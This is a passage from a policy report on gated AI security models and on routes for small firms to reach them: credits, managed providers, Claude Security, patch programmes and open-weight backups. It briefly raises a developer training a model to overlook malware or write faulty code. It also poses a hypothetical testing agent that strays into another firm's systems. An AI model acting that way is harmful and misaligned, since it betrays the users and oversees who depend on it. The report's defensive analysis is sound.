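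Gating also accounts for only part of the benefit. Opus 4.6 was publicly available when it found the 22 flaws, so some early fixes would have happened under open release. Mozilla could also have used Mythos under open release, but attackers could have used it too. Gating added a period when Mozilla had the stronger model and most attackers did not. The value of that period depends on how many of the same flaws attackers would have found before Mozilla fixed them, which nobody knows.

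The benefit could grow as the fixes accumulate. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that the browser's defects are "finite" and that defenders can now find them all. If so, a head start of a few months could protect users long after it ends. However, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more defects after Mozilla had fixed the 271 that Mythos found, so the earlier search had missed a lot. Programmers also add flaws as they write new code.

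In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla describes a repair that may last longer. Security researchers had repeatedly used one technique to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla changed the design so that the technique stopped working. When Mythos later searched for flaws, it tried the technique many times and failed. A design change like this can protect users from flaws that nobody has found yet.

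### When a fix endangers firms that update late

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 needed only 12 hours for its fastest attack. The experiment covered only the period before each update came out, but a firm that does not install the update remains exposed after that.

An early fix can therefore make a slow firm less safe for a time. Suppose criminals have a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw independently this year, and a 20% chance of building an attack from the fix within a week of its release. A firm that updates on the first day avoids nearly all of this danger, but a firm that waits a month would have been safer that year without the fix. If better open-weight models raised the chance of independent discovery to 30%, the slow firm would also gain from the fix, because it would at least be safe once it updated.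 The providers expect attackers' abilities to grow quickly, so they consider it more dangerous to leave flaws alone.

For such a firm, *g* can be negative. If *g* is −0.05 and the other example values are unchanged, a firm that would not have used the refused help still loses 5.5% less, because ten of the 100 attacks no longer happen. A firm that updates late and also needed the help loses 13.4% more.

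Firefox is easy for users to keep patched. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports that Firefox 159 contained 167 security patches, but they all arrived in one update, which most people install by restarting the browser. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A small firm's web shop takes more work, because someone has to update PHP, WordPress and its add-ons and check that orders still go through. If gated models produce many fixes for software like this, firms that update promptly will be safer, but the many that fall behind will be running software with more published flaws.

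Keeping a fix's source code private may not help for long. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic has shown Mythos recovering the details of fixes from Windows updates, for which Microsoft does not publish the source code. They have not tested whether open-weight models can do this, and they make no claim about whether such models favour attackers or defenders overall.

### Costs and benefits outside the formula

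The formula counts how often attacks succeed, but much of the refused help would reduce the damage after an attack has succeeded. For example, the refusals Hugging Face encountered may have made its break-in more expensive, but not more likely. Response and recovery are the largest part of small firms' known losses in Verizon's claims data, so leaving out the damage from successful attacks probably makes restrictions look better than they are.

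Other omissions make the restrictions look worse. The formula assumes that switching to an open-weight model doesn't hinder an attacker, although the substitute may be slower or fail more often. If half the attackers who switched became 20% less successful, the restrictions would prevent some break-ins that the formula leaves out.

The average also treats all firms as equally exposed. If the 5% of firms that would use the refused help accounted for 20% of all losses, the correct value of *u* would be 0.2, and the average loss would fall by 6.4% instead of 9.1%. Software suppliers and managed security providers are likely to be among that 5%, and a successful attack on one of them can harm hundreds of customers.

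Restrictions also affect which AI systems firms choose to depend on. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* that restrictions do more harm than good in the long run. One reason it gives is that countries may turn to Chinese AI if the US government can cut off American models, as it did in June. A European firm that chose a Chinese model for this reason would avoid the risk of a US cutoff but take on the risk that worries Saxe.

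The formula also compares today's restrictions only with open release, although providers have choices in between. They could help more defenders read malware or confirm a flaw while still refusing to write new exploits for strangers. If this halved *d* to 0.1 and let no more attackers through, the expected loss for the firm that needs the help would be 1% lower than under open release, instead of 8% higher.

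## Ways to get protection to smaller firms

A provider can use differential access to help small firms without opening its models to everyone. This means shaping access to AI security tools so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS coined the term in its 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design*, which advises developers to promote low-risk tools, vet the users of riskier ones and withhold the most dangerous from nearly everyone.

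Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, argue that permission to use a model achieves little by itself. They say neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into protection where organisations need it most. They want governments and companies to decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install the tools if necessary. As an example of building such tools, they cite a US health research agency that is spending over $40 million on software to find and repair flaws in hospital systems. One team is building a digital copy of a hospital to test the software on.

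Ee and Kraprayoon suggest two ways to choose who gets help first. One is to prioritize by how much damage a break-in would cause, which puts water and power companies first and the kitchen-equipment firm near the end of the list. The other is to prioritize by number of customers, which puts managed security providers and cloud companies first. The kitchen-equipment firm would then get help early through whichever of these providers it already pays.

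### Better filters and faster approval

More precise filters prevent mistaken refusals at no cost to the firm. Anthropic has already sharply reduced how many security requests its filters block, but each stronger model creates a reason to tighten them again. It gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic acknowledges that this model's filters still block some harmless requests and are more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

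Small firms would benefit most if public models were reliably allowed to read attack material. A model could explain what an intruder's program does and where it sends data, but decline to repair or improve the program. Malware authors would learn a little about how their code looks to an investigator, but that risk seems small compared with the benefit.

Faster approval helps firms whose work the public models still block. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, but a customer that uses Claude through a cloud company waits about five more business days for Mythos. Such a firm could apply on a Monday, hear back on Wednesday and get the model the following Wednesday, which is too late during a break-in.

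Quick checks are also easier to fool. A criminal can register a company and invent security work for it. Anthropic limits the damage by reserving its fastest review for the tier that excludes penetration testing and exploit development. A provider could also give an established customer who reports a break-in immediate, temporary permission to analyse its own logs. Criminals would then report fake break-ins, so the permission would have to be narrow.

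### OpenAI's billion dollars in credits

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training and technical support. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water, electricity and other essential services, public authorities below the national level, smaller banks, nonprofits, open-source software maintainers and "other organizations with limited security resources". The programme starts in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

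The last group on that list could include almost any small business, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* mentions only critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It also says that applying does not guarantee eligibility or funding. A water company with 30 employees or a small local bank has a good chance of qualifying, but the kitchen-equipment firm probably has none.

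There appears to be no public figure for how much of the credit recipients have used, or how much has reached smaller firms. OpenAI wants recipients to use all the credit within six months, by early March 2027. When it announced the credits, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval for Daybreak. If the whole $1 billion went on access and each recipient used $5,000 worth, OpenAI would need 200,000 recipients, 100 times as many as had approval then. It will therefore probably miss its target unless some recipients use very large amounts.

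The $1 billion figure also overstates what OpenAI is giving up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which presumably cost the company less to supply than it charges.

The price of using a model is rarely the main obstacle for a small firm. The firm is more likely to lack someone who can tell whether the model's analysis is right. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Suppose the employee at the kitchen-equipment firm has a log of 17,000 entries, as long as the one at Hugging Face, with 200 tokens in each. Reading it once would cost $27, and a long written analysis of 200,000 tokens would add $8. An agent that did both ten times would cost about $350.

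Credits work better when they come with people who can provide technical help. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities technical help and up to $1 million in free credits. OpenAI says teams checked code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that the fixes worked, without interrupting the water supply. It is now trying a similar combination with MS-ISAC, an organisation through which American state and local governments share security information.

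Without such help, credits can add to a small team's work. Aspen Digital warns that many defenders have no basis for judging a model's findings, so a programme that hands out models without helping recipients check the findings "delivers noise without signal". A recipient may also come to depend on a tool it cannot afford once the credits run out.

### Access through a security company

Most small firms already buy their security from someone else, so the simplest route is to put the restricted model in that company's hands. The firm then needs no approval of its own and nobody who can operate the model. It can get help in several forms:

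| Route | Who directs the model | What the small firm receives |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The security provider's staff | A finished report, repaired code or advice |
| Security product with a restricted model inside | The product, within limits its maker sets | Alerts, explanations and suggested fixes |
| Claude Security | Anthropic's scanning system | A list of flaws in the firm's own code, with suggested patches |

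OpenAI's partner programme covers managed services and products. CyberScoop reports that its August expansion began with 16 large companies, including IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco. By September, partners were announcing more than 35 products and services. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, SentinelOne's experts use the models to examine malware and signs of a break-in, and Sophos uses them to check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on a customer's system. The kitchen-equipment firm faced that question with PHP2Shell.

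A small security company can ask to join but may not get in. OpenAI first decides whether the company's work suits the programme, then helps it build and test the service. Anthropic has a more open application process. In October it accepted only managed services, but it now also considers products for defensive work if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

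Giving customers a model's results without access to the model is meant to prevent misuse. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that someone using a partner's tool gets a suggested patch or an alert and can't ask for an exploit. The customer also loses flexibility. If the employee at the kitchen-equipment firm wants to know something the product doesn't cover, they can ask only the vendor.

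None of these companies has published evidence that small customers suffer fewer break-ins as a result. The product descriptions come from their sellers, and many of the partners serve mainly large organisations. A restricted model may be available only in an expensive version of a service, so a small firm should ask whether its contract includes it.

#### What Claude Security offers

Claude Security searches a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs, which a person has to approve. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the system first writes a threat model of the program, then scans the code and reviews its own findings to remove false alarms. It checks again when programmers change something. A Mythos model does the scanning, but the customer cannot use that model for anything else.

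Customers pay only for the tokens Claude Security uses. Anthropic is also giving eligible customers up to $25,000 in credits a month for two months, until 31 December 2026. But Claude Security is available only on Claude's Enterprise plan, so a small firm on the Team plan cannot use it. A separate plugin for Claude Code uses similar technology with whatever models the customer's account includes.

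Customers may scan only code that they own and have all the necessary rights to scan, which rules out programs they license from others. The kitchen-equipment firm could check the few hundred lines that connect its shop to the stockroom, but not the accounting program it bought, so it would gain little from an Enterprise plan used for scanning. A software company would gain much more, but its list of unrepaired flaws would become a new target, because anyone who broke into its Claude account could use the list to plan an attack.

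#### Who is liable for misuse

Suppose a managed security provider uses an AI agent to test the kitchen-equipment shop's security, and the agent strays into the systems of another business on the same rented server. The other business would probably claim first against the provider, whose staff ran the agent. It might also claim against the shop, which ordered the test, or the model's developer. The outcome would depend on the country's law, what the shop authorised and how carefully the provider supervised the agent.

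The provider's contract with OpenAI or Anthropic would largely determine whether it could recover any of the money. OpenAI's public account of the partner programme describes safeguards, monitoring and human review, but does not mention who pays for losses. Anthropic requires any company that serves customers this way to accept a partner agreement. A provider should therefore assume that it is responsible to its customers, and check that its insurance covers work by AI agents.

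Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, advises providers to state in their contracts which systems they may test and who can authorise risky steps, and to keep records of what the model did. The kitchen-equipment firm could use those records to check whether its provider stayed within the agreed limits. Ticong also warns providers without experienced testers not to treat a restricted model as a shortcut into penetration testing, and suggests they bring in a specialist.

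Serving many firms through one company also concentrates the risk. An intruder who takes over a provider with 200 customers may gain access to a powerful model and 200 networks. Strong sign-in and separate accounts for each customer reduce this risk but do not remove it.

### Fixing software before it reaches the firm

A repair to PHP or Linux is free and protects every firm that installs it, including those that have never used an AI model. The obstacle is that AI now finds flaws faster than the people who maintain the software can repair them.

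Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about six weeks. Aspen Digital tracked repairs for one part of that work, in which Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, 1,587 of these had been confirmed as real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, or about one in seven. This was an early count, and many more repairs may have followed, but several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

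OpenAI designed Patch the Planet to deal with this problem and runs it with Trail of Bits, a security consultancy. It announced the initiative on 22 June 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* lists expert-reviewed research, patches, testing and technical support among the help on offer. Maintainers should therefore receive reports of flaws that have been checked, with proposed fixes, instead of a pile of machine-written warnings.

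OpenAI rightly says in ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* that "vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." But there appear to be no published results showing how many repairs Patch the Planet has produced, or how quickly. The number of patches users have installed would measure its success better than the number of flaws it finds.

Anthropic has a $35 million fund for the same purpose. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced it in August, and TNW lists its aims:

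- repairing flaws in widely used projects;
- automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy;
- designing software so that whole types of attack stop working.

The third aim could help firms that update slowly the most, because one redesign can prevent many later emergencies. However, the fund gives credits for Anthropic's models. TNW points out that credits are not maintainers, so they mainly help projects that already have someone to do the work. A grant that paid a maintainer's salary might achieve more at a project like PHP, where a staff shortage had delayed a repair for months.

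More repairs also mean more updates, and attackers can use each update to find the flaw it fixed. Programmes like these protect a small firm only if updates install automatically or someone makes time to install them. A hosting company that updates PHP for all its customers could do more for the bakery than any AI tool the owner might buy.

### Keeping an open-weight model ready

A firm can also set up an open-weight model in case a hosted one refuses a request. The backup doesn't depend on the provider's filters, approval process or account decisions. Some open-weight models still refuse security requests, so the firm has to test the model beforehand on old logs and harmless malware samples.

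Cisco Talos describes several ways to do this. A company can buy the hardware, rent capacity from a firm that runs models for others, or use a hosted model for most work and send refused requests to a smaller model of its own. The costs below are rough estimates, and the rental figure assumes eight processors at $4 an hour each.

| Set-up | Approximate cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A 27-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer with a good graphics card | $3,000 | Weaker analysis |
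| GLM-5.2 on four of Nvidia's small AI computers | $16,000, at their 2025 launch price | Slow answers, and someone has to connect and maintain the machines |
| GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre processors for three days | $2,300 | The logs leave the firm, and someone has to set up the model |

The smallest set-up is affordable because the model's 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make it up) take only about 14 gigabytes when compressed. A good graphics card can hold them and still have room for the text the model has to process. But a smaller model is more likely to make mistakes when analyzing a scrambled program, and an employee without security training may not notice them.

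Buying hardware to run GLM-5.2 makes little sense for one small firm. At these prices, the firm would need to have about seven serious break-ins before buying became cheaper than renting. However, Cisco Talos warns that dedicated rental capacity is often scarce and that shared machines may bring back the filters the customer wanted to avoid.

Privacy is the better reason for a firm to own the computer that runs the model. Logs from a break-in can contain customers' names, working passwords and details of how to get back in. A contract may forbid the firm to send such data to a provider that stores it, and Anthropic stores data sent to Mythos by default. Running a model on the firm's own computer avoids sending the logs to a provider, but it keeps them private only if the intruder does not control that computer too.

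#### The objection to Chinese models

In early July 2026, six of the seven best open-weight models were Chinese, by Aspen Digital's count. This has raised fears of censorship, spying and dependence on an untrustworthy supplier, especially when users enter sensitive information. In mid-July, the US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

The strength of this objection depends on what the model can do on the firm's network. Passwords typed into a Chinese company's website go to that company, while a downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection cannot send them anywhere. But its developer could have trained it to overlook certain malware or write faulty code, and disconnecting the computer would not reveal that. The danger is greatest when the model can run commands or change programs, and much smaller when an investigator uses it for a week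 to explain logs, checks its main findings another way and then deletes the model.

If the kitchen-equipment firm avoids GLM-5.2 and a hosted model refuses to read the company's logs, the firm may never find out which passwords the intruder took. For most firms in that position, the known break-in is a more pressing danger than possible sabotage by GLM-5.2's developer. A firm that supplies the US government has more reason to avoid Chinese models, since it could lose contracts under a ban.

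American companies are working on substitutes. At the end of July, Nvidia and other companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which aims to give defenders open tools they can trust and control, Aspen Digital reports.

Cisco has released small open-weight models called Antares for verified defenders. According to Aspen Digital, they search code repositories for vulnerabilities. That would suit a software company that cannot send its code outside, but investigating a break-in is a different task. A firm choosing between American and Chinese models should test them on the work it expects to do.

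### Public and shared schemes

Public schemes can give smaller firms a person to call, which credits and software do not. Their main weaknesses are that they are small and focus on essential services.

The Water Watch Center in the United States is a good example, although an industry association, the National Rural Water Association, runs it. The association works with DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of the hacker conference DEF CON, to offer small water utilities free 24-hour monitoring and help with break-ins. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes rural water utilities as some of the country's most vulnerable operators of essential services.

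Nearly 100 utilities contacted the centre between August and late November, and the first were already being monitored, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026). Of the country's about 50,000 community drinking water systems, 91% serve small or rural communities, so about one in 450 of these had made contact. The centre is new, but it would need far more staff to reach most small systems.

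In an executive order in June, President Trump told CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to help essential services get security tools. Aspen Digital suggests that CISA also publish a catalogue of useful models, with worked examples, instructions for checking results and training. Publishing the catalogue more widely would cost almost nothing, so small firms outside the priority sectors could use it too.

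Local help may suit ordinary firms better than a national programme. Ann Cleaveland of the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed Project Kaleidoscope, which would link existing cybersecurity clinics, regional monitoring centres and volunteer corps. Someone from a nearby clinic could visit a bakery, turn on two-factor sign-in and test its backups. None of this requires a restricted model. If the clinic could use one, it could also help after a break-in, but it would need to vet its volunteers and agree with each firm on what they may access.

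Firms in the same trade could also share a model. Cisco Talos proposes, as a speculative idea, that industry groups already exchanging security warnings jointly pay for a model and set its rules themselves. A thousand small retailers could together afford hardware that none of them would buy alone. They would have to agree on what the model may do, and they would all need it at once if an attack hit the shop software they all use.

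### What would suit each kind of firm

#### The 40-person firm

The kitchen-equipment firm should spend first on updates, backups, secure sign-in and an arrangement with someone it can reach after a break-in, such as a managed security provider or its insurer. The employee should ask whether that company has approval to use restricted models for customers, how quickly it responds and whether an investigation costs extra.

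A firm that already pays for Claude or ChatGPT can apply for verified access now. Applying costs little, though the stronger sign-in rules may affect every colleague with an account. The firm does not need its own AI hardware, but it should save its logs where an intruder cannot delete them, so that an investigator or a model can analyse them after an attack.

#### A small software company

The software company with 100 employees should start by scanning its source code with a public model or the Claude Code plugin. If it already has an Enterprise plan, it can use Claude Security and any remaining launch credits. It should also apply for Defense Access so it can check which reported flaws are exploitable before deciding what to repair first.

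The company's main expense will probably be programmers' time. If a scan finds 40 real flaws and each takes half a day to repair and test, the work will take 20 working days. If the manager buys the scan without setting aside that time, the flaws will go unfixed and customers will be no safer. If the company also maintains an open-source program, it can apply to Patch the Planet for help with the repairs and to OpenAI for credits.

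#### A managed security provider

A provider with 200 small customers has the strongest case for every kind of access. It can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access and then for permission to serve customers, and it can ask to join OpenAI's partner programme. If both approved it, the provider would have a second hosted model to use when one refused a request or became unavailable.

The provider is also well placed to run a private open-weight model. A $16,000 set-up that would be wasteful for one firm costs $80 per customer when 200 share it, and the provider's staff would use it often enough to learn its faults. They should test it on past incidents, keep each customer's data separate and tell customers which model they use, since some may object to a Chinese one. The provider will also need enough investigators to check the model's findings if the same attack hits several customers in one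 night.
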